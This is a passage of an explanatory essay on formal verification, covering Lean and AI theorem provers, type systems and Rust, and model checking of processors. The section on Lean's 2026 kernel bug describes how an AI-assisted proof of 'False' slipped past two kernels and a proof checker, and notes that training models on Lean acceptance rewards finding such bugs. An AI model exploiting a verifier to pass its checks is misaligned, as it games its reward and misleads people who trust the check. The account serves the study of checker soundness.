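Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, intending it for software verification. He had already written Z3, a solver that many software-checking tools rely on, and he wanted to combine that sort of automation with the small trusted kernel of a proof assistant. Like Rocq, Lean stores proofs and checks them by type checking. By 2015 users were formalising abstract algebra with it.

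In 2017 mathematicians and computer scientists started mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Every definition and lemma used in a formal proof must already exist in the system, so a newcomer to a proof assistant that lacks a large library may spend years on preliminaries. Mathlib's contributors review each other's work and fit it into one consistent whole. By October 2026 the library had reached 2.5 million lines, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

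AI developers had a different use for Lean, which was checking a model's attempts at proofs during training. Training by trial and error requires a quick and reliable check of each attempt. Lean does this automatically, whereas prose proofs need an expert to read them. Google DeepMind described the best-known early system, AlphaProof, in *Nature* in November 2025. A language model translated mathematics problems written in ordinary language into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof practised on them, learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated statement. For the hardest problems, the system generated millions of variations of each problem and trained on them before answering.

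At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. Together with a second system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard, though people had translated the problems into Lean and the computation took days. A year later, Harmonic's system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard with Lean proofs.

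AI was soon applied to research mathematics as well. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a prover from the start-up Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. In some cases it has settled an open research problem in about 24 hours without help. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts, which covered 372 problems, on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

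The Lean code mattered because no group of referees could read 722 papers quickly. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI counted 300 main results with Lean proofs, about 42 per cent of the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day. None had Lean code, but the same sign error accounted for all three withdrawals, so they are weak evidence that the formalised papers are safer.

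### What a Lean check establishes

If Lean accepts a proof, and the kernel is sound, then the formal statement follows from the axioms. Whether the formal statement is the theorem in the paper is a separate matter. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
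```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any proof of it.

The Xena Project found a more basic mismatch in OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly 250 that might prove it. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that each piece of code covered the main result, so the work was unfinished rather than deceptive, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" would still have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

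An expert can usually read and judge a short statement, but some are long. Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena Project reported having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the theorem's most exotic groups. Writing such definitions is the informal step that De Millo and colleagues pointed to, and 5,600 lines leave a lot of room for error.

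Three further checks are more mechanical. First, the code has to compile, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the Xena Project could compile it only after Anthropic lent it a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Second, the proof must use only the accepted axioms, since anyone can make a theorem trivial by adding it as an axiom. Third, the proof should also pass a check by a second kernel.

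Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The sample is tiny and comes from a small site, but the errors were in what people had written about the proofs, and kernels do not check those descriptions.

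### The kernel bug of 2026

Lean's kernel itself failed in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. When Lean's kernel processes certain nested data types, it builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in the fields of the original type, it vanished from the auxiliary one, and the kernel never checked it. By putting an invalid term there, a user could prove "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end catches such terms, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July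 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed the week before. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the exploit also worked against Comparator, the tool that checks whether a submitted proof matches a trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms.

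In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) applies a lesson from Milner's design to recursive data types. He observes that Isabelle and HOL construct these types outside the kernel from a few simple rules, while Lean builds them into the kernel. Constructing them outside is tedious, but a mistake there can't produce a false theorem. The location of the bug supports his argument. Paulson, whose own system competes with Lean and has also had soundness bugs, doubted the value of stored proofs too. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

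Two days later de Moura reported several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which an OpenAI researcher had found using a security-focused AI. Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Independent checking therefore helps, though Lean's release notes describe a later bug whose bogus proof nanoda accepted. False results can also occur without a faulty kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of an error in how it splits strings of text.

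The developers responded by proving a kernel correct. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, a correctly compiled con-leche can never accept a proof of "False". Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof, so a sceptic must still trust the old kernel for that one theorem. A compiler bug could also undermine the guarantee, so Breitner used AI to produce a Rust version, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

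When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people who wanted to verify it turned to con-leche. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But training models to produce proofs that Lean accepts creates an incentive to find such bugs.

### Which payoffs people foresaw

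Proof assistants were originally meant to check proofs about programs, a use McCarthy had proposed by 1962. Gordon deliberately chose to apply them to hardware. De Bruijn intended Automath for mathematics in 1967, so that use was also foreseen, though by someone outside the effort to prove software correct.

ML is a mixed case because Milner's group designed it for one prover, but by 1979 Milner was already describing it as "a general purpose programming language". Nothing suggests that he expected a family of languages to follow.

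Almost no one seems to have expected AI systems to use proof assistants. zoep, who works on verified compilers, writes that most people in the field "could not have anticipated" models that produce long formal proofs. One such model, with occasional guidance, took about four days to write a 7,800-line Rocq proof comparable to one that had taken zoep several months by hand. Milner had separated proof search from proof checking to save memory and let users write their own tactics. The same separation now lets mathematicians use proofs from a model whose reasoning they could not otherwise trust.

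## Type systems in everyday programming languages

Milner's group gave ML strict types so that users of LCF could not forge theorems. In most other programs, the same kind of checking serves to prevent mix-ups between kinds of value. Before a program runs, a type checker works out what kind of value each expression will produce, and it rejects the program if, for example, text might turn up where a multiplication needs a number. If the program passes, the checker has proved a small theorem, that no such mix-up can occur on any input. It proves this again every time someone compiles the program.

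Researchers call type systems a lightweight formal method because the guarantee is partial, the proof is mostly automatic, and the checker is part of a compiler that programmers need anyway. Tom Melham, who wrote HOL's data type package, is said to have remarked that formal methods will have no significant impact until people who don't understand them can use them. Type systems met that condition long ago, although the earliest had little to do with proof. Fortran had types in the 1950s so that its compiler could choose efficient instructions for different kinds of number.

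### What a type checker proves

A type system is sound if a program that passes the checker can never commit the errors the system covers. In 1994 Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen introduced what became the standard way to prove this. They treated a running program as an expression that changes in small steps, and they proved two facts about it:

- **Progress:** a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.
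- **Preservation:** if a well-typed expression takes a step, the result has the same type.

The expression (2 + 3) × 4 has the type "integer". It is not yet a value, so by progress it can take a step, which turns it into 5 × 4. By preservation this is still an integer expression, so it can take another step and become 20, which is a value. By contrast, "two" × 4 is stuck, because it isn't a value and the language has no rule for multiplying text. Together, progress and preservation show that a well-typed program never gets stuck, however long it runs, just as Hoare's loop invariant covers any number of passes. They do not show that the program ever finishes or that its result is what the programmer intended.

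A language's designer has to prove soundness only once. After that, the type checker only has to check that each new program is well typed.

To stay automatic, a type checker must reject some harmless programs. For example, it rejects a program with a type error in one branch of a conditional even if that branch never runs. Most type systems do not detect division by zero or out-of-range array positions. Safe languages catch bad positions while the program runs, as Hoare's Algol compiler did. The faulty binary search therefore passes Java's type checker, then stops with an error when it computes a negative midpoint.

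### Inferring a type

Programmers in ML rarely have to write types, because the compiler can work them out. The method is called Hindley–Milner inference, after Milner and the logician Roger Hindley. Here is a function that applies another function twice:

```
fun twice f x = f (f x)
```

The compiler starts by giving `f` an unknown type *a* and `x` an unknown type *b*. It then collects equations:

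1. The inner call applies `f` to `x`, so `f` must be a function from *b* to some type *c*. That gives *a* = *b* → *c*.
2. The outer call applies `f` to a result of type *c*, so *a* = *c* → *d*, where *d* is the type of the final result.
3. Both equations describe the same `f`, so *b* → *c* must equal *c* → *d*. Hence *b* = *c* and *c* = *d*.

All the unknowns reduce to *b*, and the compiler infers that `twice` has the type (*b* → *b*) → *b* → *b*, for any type *b*. `twice` therefore accepts a function that doubles a number or one that reverses text. If a programmer passes it a function that turns numbers into text, *b* would have to be both "number" and "text", so the compiler reports an error.

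Type inference is automatic, whereas Hoare's method needs a person to supply the loop invariants. Contrived programs can make inference extremely slow, but ordinary ones do not. However, the inferred type is only a weak theorem about the program. A function that ignores `f` and returns `x` could have the same type as `twice`, which applies `f` to `x` and then applies `f` again to the result.

### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

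In C and C++, the programmer decides when to release memory, so a pointer can outlive the data it refers to. Reading through such a pointer is a use-after-free error, which attackers can often exploit. Most safe languages prevent it with garbage collection, in which the running program looks for memory it no longer needs, but developers of operating systems usually find that too costly. Rust, a language from Mozilla that reached version 1.0 in 2015, prevents the error through its type system instead. The Rust compiler rejects this program:

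```
let mut v = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The vector `v` keeps its numbers in one block of memory, and `first` points to the start of that block. The block has room for only three numbers, so `push` has to obtain a larger block, copy the numbers and release the old block. The last line would then print whatever occupies the released memory. A C++ compiler generally accepts the equivalent program. Rust's compiler stops with the message "cannot borrow `v` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable".

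The message refers to two rules. Under the ownership rule, each value has exactly one owner. Assigning a vector to a second variable moves it there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program releases the memory. Under the borrowing rule, other parts of the program may use a value temporarily through references. At any moment, a value may have many read-only references or a single reference that can change it, but not both.

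In the example, `first` borrows from `v` for reading until the program last uses `first`. During the borrow, as Brown University's *References and Borrowing* explains, `v` loses its permission to change, which `push` needs. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the borrow ends before the `push` and the program compiles. The rule is deliberately cautious. The compiler would reject the original order even if the vector had spare room, when `push` would not move anything and the order would be harmless.

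These rules came from research on logic and languages. In Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, published in 1987, using an assumption consumes it. Wadler's *A taste of linear logic* compares a theorem, which people can use repeatedly, with a cake, which they can eat only once. A linear type system requires a program to use certain values exactly once, and Rust's moves follow a looser version of this rule that allows at most one use. Other researchers, working on Standard ML, grouped memory into regions, each of which a program releases all at once, and used types to check that no pointer outlives its region. *Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone* (Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues, 2002) applied regions to Cyclone, a type-safe language derived from C.

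Pearce (2020), in *A Lightweight Formalism for Reference Lifetimes and Borrowing in Rust*, traces both of Rust's main ideas to this work and says Cyclone influenced Rust heavily. In *Influences*, Rust's developers also credit Cyclone for memory regions and Standard ML and OCaml for type inference, but they credit C++ for smart pointers and moves. The first stable version of Rust came 28 years after linear logic. Girard's subject was proofs in general, so this part of Rust's ancestry lies in logic, not in attempts to verify programs.

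### What RustBelt proved

Cyclone and similar languages never reached mainstream use. In *RustBelt*, Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) suggest this is because no automatic checker can approve every safe trick that low-level programmers use, so earlier designs either banned too many tricks or had types so elaborate that programmers had to write proofs to satisfy the checker. Rust's designers kept the rules simple but allowed blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers may use pointers that the compiler does not track. Rust's standard libraries rely on such blocks, but their developers promised that using the libraries through their ordinary functions could not cause a memory error.

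When Jung and colleagues began, nobody had proved that promise, and users had already found several ways to break it. Progress and preservation could not settle the matter, because that method assumes a fixed set of typing rules, and each library with unsafe code in effect adds a new one. RustBelt instead translates every type into a statement, in a logic designed for reasoning about ownership of memory, of what it means to hold a value of that type. The proof has three parts:

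1. Every ordinary typing rule is true under this translation.
2. A program that satisfies the translation never performs an undefined operation, such as reading released memory.
3. Each library with unsafe code has a condition of its own to meet, which someone must prove separately.

Jung and colleagues proved the first two parts in Rocq, and proved the third for several important libraries, including the locks that let parts of a program take turns with shared data. According to Pearce, the whole proof is about 17,500 lines long.

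The theorem covers a simplified language modelled on Rust, and versions of the libraries rewritten in that language, but not the compiler. The language omits traits, which describe operations that many types share, and assumes a simpler kind of memory than real processors provide. The work still uncovered a previously unknown error in Rust itself. Pearce tested a smaller model on more than 500 billion tiny programs, then compared it with the real compiler on 2 billion and found one confirmed compiler bug. Companies such as Dropbox adopted Rust before anyone had proved even the simplified version safe.

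### Memory-safety flaws in Android

The best industrial evidence comes from Google, which has been writing new low-level Android code in Rust. Memory-safety errors made up more than 70 per cent of Android's security vulnerabilities in each year from 2019 to 2021. Their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not merely due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

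Rust cannot account for all of that fall. Google added more C++ than Rust to Android until about 2024. It also wrote parts of the system in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and introduced a memory allocator that makes some errors harmless.

Vander Stoep's comparison of flaws per line of code is more direct. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even ten flaws in the Rust code would give a rate 500 times lower than that for C and C++. The one known flaw, a write past the end of a buffer in an image library, was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust. Google fixed it before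 release, and the memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway.

Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of Android developers. The Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review, and Google rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These figures are less conclusive, because nobody assigned tasks to languages at random, and engineers may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. They do suggest that the compiler's demands had not slowed the team down overall.

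### How many ordinary bugs types catch

Memory errors are the kind of mistake Rust's type system is designed to exclude. Whether types reduce bugs in general is harder to establish.

*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) measured what share of fixed JavaScript bugs static type checkers could have caught. JavaScript has no such checker of its own and converts values silently, so a function meant to add 3 and 0 will return "30" if the 0 arrives as text. Two add-on checkers, Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow, can catch such errors if programmers annotate variables with types. Gao and colleagues picked 400 fixed bugs at random from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each bug, they retrieved the code from just before the fix, added annotations around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers. Each checker caught 60 bugs, or 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence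 interval of 11.5 to 18.5 per cent.

This design compares the same code with and without types, so differences between programmers cannot explain the result. It probably understates the benefit, because it includes only bugs already committed to a public project and misses those a checker would have caught as developers wrote the code. On the other hand, the researchers knew where each bug was when they chose the annotations. The result also depends on the checker. Stricter treatment of missing values, a single new feature in TypeScript 2.0, accounted for 22 of its 60 catches. Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78 per cent were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do, which a type checker cannot find unless someone expresses the intended behaviour in the types.

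A larger and better-known study, published in 2014 by Baishakhi Ray and three colleagues, compared 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million recorded changes. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix", and adjusted for each project's age, size, activity and number of developers. They reported that 11 languages had unusually many or few bug fixes, and that functional languages, which include ML, had slightly fewer than others. Many readers took this as evidence that static types prevent bugs.

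In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) obtained the data but could repeat only part of the analysis. They then cleaned and reanalysed the data. Some files counted as TypeScript dated from 2003, years before the language existed, because they were files of translated text with the same file extension. Professional developers checked a sample of the changes labelled as bug fixes and found that 36 per cent were not, including one about "infix" operators, a word that contains "fix". After corrections, only four languages still differed significantly from the average, and the differences were tiny. Berger and colleagues did not attempt a full reproduction with new data because they doubted it would settle anything.

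Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that Berger's team had largely confirmed their findings and used an overly strict statistical correction. They pointed out that they had always called the association weak and warned that it might reflect the kind of people who choose certain languages. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019) continued the dispute the same month. But both sides accept that the effects are small and may not exist.

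Even a clear difference between languages would not have shown that types caused it. In the reanalysis, the language with the fewest predicted bug fixes was Clojure, which has no static type checker. Another paper called *To Type or Not to Type* (2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript projects and found that bug fixes made up 12.6 per cent of changes in the JavaScript projects and 20.6 per cent in the TypeScript ones. This could mean that typed projects have more bugs, or that their developers find and record more of them. Gao and colleagues' 15 per cent is better evidence of what a checker can catch, though it does not measure how much more reliable the finished software would be.

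Types can also guide AI systems as they write code. A language model produces a program in small pieces, each usually a word or less. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that blocks a piece if no continuation could make the program well typed. In tests with TypeScript, the method more than halved compilation errors across a range of models. It is designed to prevent such errors, so the more informative result is that the programs also did what the task required more often.

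### Why programmers accepted this form of proof

Types usually guarantee much less than full verification does, as a sorting function shows. Its type may establish that it takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers, but a function that returns its input unchanged has the same type. In Rocq and Lean, a programmer can write a type that means "a sorted list with the same elements as the input", but someone then has to supply a proof, which brings back the labour that made full verification so expensive. The designers of most mainstream languages stopped at about the point where the compiler could no longer do the checking without such help.

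Within that limit, types avoided several difficulties that had kept programmers from writing proofs. Programmers don't have to write a separate specification. They add annotations a few characters long, and the compiler can infer many of those. Gao and colleagues needed to add about two words or symbols, on average, to detect each bug. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection that programs keep changing hardly applies to a type checker, because it rechecks the program within seconds or minutes of a change and usually points to the line if something broke.

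Types also have benefits besides catching bugs, few of which a proof of full correctness offered programmers. Compilers use types to produce faster code, and editors use them to suggest what a programmer might write next. Types also document what a function expects, and this documentation can't fall out of date because the compiler checks it.

Rust takes more effort than most languages. Rust's *Ownership and Lifetimes* says programmers have to "prove to the compiler that everything is sound". But they can do this by rearranging code until the error messages stop, without learning any logic, and they can use an `unsafe` block where the rules are too strict. TypeScript's designers gave up soundness to make it work smoothly with existing JavaScript, so a variable can hold a value of the wrong type even in a fully annotated program. TypeScript became popular anyway, which suggests that many programmers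 wanted help finding mistakes more than a guarantee.

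## Model checking of computer chips

Chip companies had more reason than most programmers to want a guarantee, because they cannot easily fix a processor after selling it. From the mid-1990s, Intel and AMD proved important parts of their processors correct. Some of their methods came from model checking, which automatically searches through the states of a finite model. This automates much of the work that Hoare's method leaves to people. If a property fails, the model checker prints the steps that lead to the failure.

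### Two processes and a lock

Suppose two processes share a printer, and a lock should stop them from using it at the same time. Each process is idle (I), waiting for the lock (W) or using the printer (U). An idle process may start waiting. A waiting process may take the lock and start using the printer, unless the other process holds the lock. A process that is using the printer may release the lock and become idle. Only one process changes state at each step.

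Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". Two properties of the lock are:

```
G not (U1 and U2)
G (W2 implies F U2)
```

The first, that the processes never use the printer together, is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The second, that process 2 eventually gets the printer whenever it is waiting, is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

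The model checker starts with both processes idle, written II, and follows every possible move. It reaches II, WI, IW, WW, UI, IU, UW and WU, but never UU. Because it has searched every reachable state, this proves that the safety property holds. If checking the lock and taking it were separate steps, both processes could find it free before either took it. The checker would then reach UU and print the moves that led there. Testers often miss such errors because they depend on exact timing.

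The liveness property fails because process 2 can wait forever. From WW, process 1 can take the lock (UW), release it (IW) and ask for it again (WW), and it can repeat this loop without end. The designer can fix this by giving the lock to whichever process asked first. The model then has two versions of WW, one for each order of asking, and a search of its nine states finds no such loop.

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, which philosophers had developed, to reason about programs. Hoare's postconditions apply only when a program finishes, so temporal logic suited operating systems and other programs that should run forever. But people still had to construct the proofs. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and his student Allen Emerson published a way to check a finite system against a temporal formula automatically, which became known as model checking. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis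 developed the same idea independently in France. Clarke had written his doctoral thesis on Hoare's logic, so model checking came directly out of the effort to prove programs correct, although it gave up on programs with unlimited states.

### From twenty latches to 10^20 states

A circuit with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so every extra bit doubles the number. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. The first model checkers stored each state separately. According to Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001), this generally limited them to designs with fewer than a million states, or circuits with about twenty latches, each of which stores one bit. A circuit with 67 bits has about 1.5 × 10^20 states. A computer examining a billion states a second would take about 4,700 years to check them all.

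In 1986 Randal Bryant published efficient methods for working with binary decision diagrams, which can describe a huge set of states without listing its members. Each diagram is a flowchart that tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It stores identical parts only once. For example, the set of all 67-bit states with an odd number of 1s has about 7 × 10^19 members. But the flowchart only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it needs one test for the first bit and two for each later bit, or 133 in total.

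Symbolic model checking searches with sets of states instead of single states. It begins with a diagram of the starting states, computes a diagram of all states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear. For the original lock, the successive sets of new states are {II}, {WI, IW}, {WW, UI, IU} and {UW, WU}. This saves nothing on such a small system, but *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) used the method to reach more than 10^20 states. Within a few years, refinements had raised this past 10^100.

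Those numbers can be misleading, because the time and memory needed depend on the size of the diagrams, which are small only when the set has a regular structure. Bryant later proved that the diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially whatever the order of the bits. Engineers now also use SAT solvers for bounded model checking, which checks for errors that occur within a fixed number of steps.

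### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel considered this an extremely minor technical problem, but after weeks of mockery it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, which cost it $475 million.

The Pentium divides by a method like long division, looking up each digit of the quotient in a table. Intel said that a script error had left five entries out of the table. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the chip's circuitry and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, five of which could cause wrong answers. A designer who believes that no division can reach an entry has no reason to test it, but someone attempting a proof would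 have to show that each missing entry is unreachable, which is impossible for those five.

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who worked on verification at Intel, say the company has focused on formally verifying arithmetic since the bug. Its first concerted effort, on the Pentium Pro, was a research project that combined a form of model checking with other methods. For the Pentium 4, the chip's own developers did the verification.

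AMD used a proof assistant to check division on its K5, a competitor to the Pentium. The K5 performed division with microcode, a short program stored in the chip. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann checked the program with ACL2, the successor to Boyer and Moore's prover, and describe the proof in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (1998). Lynch had led the development of the microcode at AMD.

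To divide p by d, the microcode first looks up a rough value x for 1/d, then twice replaces x with x(2 − xd). If d is 1.5 and the first guess is 0.6, the next values are 0.66 and 0.6666, close to the true value of two thirds. The microcode then uses the final x to compute four pieces of the quotient and adds them. Under the theorem, the result is the exact quotient correctly rounded, for every pair of numbers in the processor's largest format with a nonzero divisor.

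Moore and colleagues assumed that the adder, multiplier and other hardware units worked correctly. They left infinities and other special values to exhaustive testing. The proof exposed no bug in the division microcode, but a similar proof for square roots did lead to a change, as Russinoff describes in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*. For later processors, AMD automatically translated the hardware description itself into ACL2, according to Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover*. This removed much of the risk of proving something about an inaccurate copy.

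The ACL2 proofs are also an example of one part of the search for correct software funding another. Military agencies helped fund ACL2, as they had its predecessor, and AMD paid for the division proof.

### Replacing tests at Intel

Intel at first did most of its formal verification in addition to a full programme of testing. In 2009, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that formal verification had become the main method of finding errors in the Core i7's execution cluster before manufacture. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. The team still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but it dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting cases and use random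 inputs to try to cover them all.

The team's main technique was symbolic simulation. Ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and follows the signals through the circuit. Symbolic simulation can put a variable on the wire instead, so that each output is a formula, which the tool stores as a binary decision diagram. One run then covers many inputs, which matters because an instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2^160 possible input combinations, too many to test one by one.

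The tool follows an operation for a fixed number of clock cycles and, unlike the model checking in the lock example, does not search all reachable states. Control logic was harder because its circuits feed back into one another. The engineers had to write an invariant for it, as Hoare's method requires for loops, and the invariant had about 800 parts.

The project took about twenty person-years, and its team was about the same size as one that relied on testing, or slightly larger. Three of this cluster's bugs reached the manufactured chip, fewer than from any other cluster. The comparison is encouraging but not controlled, because the clusters do different jobs and arithmetic suited the method. The formal work also missed two more bugs, which full-chip simulation caught.

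Of those five bugs, two were in logic the team had not yet finished verifying, and the other three involved wrong specifications. In one case, both the design and the specification had inherited outdated material from an earlier processor, so they matched but were both wrong. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned about this lack of independence.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why companies find it hard to adopt proof gradually. If a team has already tested a design well, a little formal verification finds nothing new and a thorough effort finds only a few obscure bugs, so the return looks poor either way. At Intel, proof became competitive on cost when it replaced tests, which was possible only because earlier projects had left the team with reusable code and experience.

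*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that formal verification of execution clusters had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. After researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let attackers extract secret data from processors, Intel adapted the symbolic simulation it used for this verification to look for leaks, and found some previously unknown potential ones.

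### Why chips came before software

Proof became routine for chips before software largely because engineers can divide a chip into blocks, and many operations within a block end after a fixed number of clock cycles. Most of the Core i7's microinstructions therefore needed no invariant for the calculation itself. Software is full of loops and data structures with no fixed limit, and Microsoft's SLAM, which checks device drivers, first has to reduce each program to a simpler model. Chips also have a finite number of states, but this alone cannot explain the difference, because a computer running a program is finite too, with billions of bits of memory.

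Chip designers also write in a few standard hardware languages, chiefly Verilog and its relatives. A verification tool can read the same description that other tools turn into a circuit. The builders of security kernels usually had proofs only about a specification separate from the code.

Division can be specified in one sentence, but Intel's informal description of its instructions fills two volumes. A new processor must still run old programs, so much of the specification already existed and stayed stable, which helped more than brevity did. Equivalence checking, a common kind of check, needs no new specification. It compares a designer's description of a circuit with a more detailed version derived from it, using the first as the specification for the second.

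The cost of errors was probably the decisive incentive. According to Kaivola and colleagues, Intel's projects had routinely chosen formal verification only where a missed error would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra work. Software companies can usually send out a correction. Chip companies have since gained some ability to do the same, and Welcome to the Jungle's *The Pentium Chip Error* credits the Pentium bug with leading to microcode that can be reloaded after sale. But new microcode cannot change a chip's circuits, and a faulty design that reaches the factory still causes months of delay.

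### Whole chips still depend on simulation

Even at Intel, the proofs covered only parts of a processor. One of the three bugs that escaped in the Core i7 arose between two parts. The execution cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result. Engineers look for such errors by simulating the full chip, though the Core i7 simulation ran at only two or three clock cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. All of Intel's simulation before manufacture, on a large server farm, covered no more than a few minutes of the real chip's operation.

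Simulation remains the dominant method, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). It is not keeping up well. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents working on chips said their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Siemens sells verification tools, but it does not blame the fall on a lack of them, and the survey cannot identify a cause. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to interactions between hardware, software and power use, which can make a product fail even when every block is correct and every formal property passes.

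AI is now common in this work, though mostly for separate tasks. *AI in Functional Verification* (Verification Academy, 2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of the same survey's 604 participants used AI beyond trials, but only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly across verification. These figures include older machine-learning methods. The three main suppliers of chip-design software all sell AI agents, but the older tools still check the agents' work, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

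AI agents can write the properties to check. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Infineon had agents find parts of a design that the existing properties did not exercise and write new properties to cover them. A formal tool then tried to prove the new properties. With GPT-5, coverage rose from 70 to 92 per cent on one design but only from 46 to 54 per cent on another. On both designs, a smaller share of the properties passed than before, so the agents had also added some that were false or too hard for the tool.

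AI can also repair designs. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, Das, Jha and colleagues (2026) put artificial bugs into an open-source processor and asked GPT-5.5 to fix them. In one test they reversed a condition, so that the circuit treated data in its fast local memory as missing. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 suggested an irrelevant change. When the researchers added a property that the model checker had found to fail, GPT-5.5 corrected the reversed condition.

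Overall, the method repaired up to 98 per cent of single-line bugs and 93 per cent of those spread over several lines. A repair counted as correct if the design then passed every property, so an error that no property covered could survive. The researchers had also narrowed each bug to a block of a few hundred lines. They relied on properties people had written, because two AI property generators they had tried on another chip produced mostly useless results.

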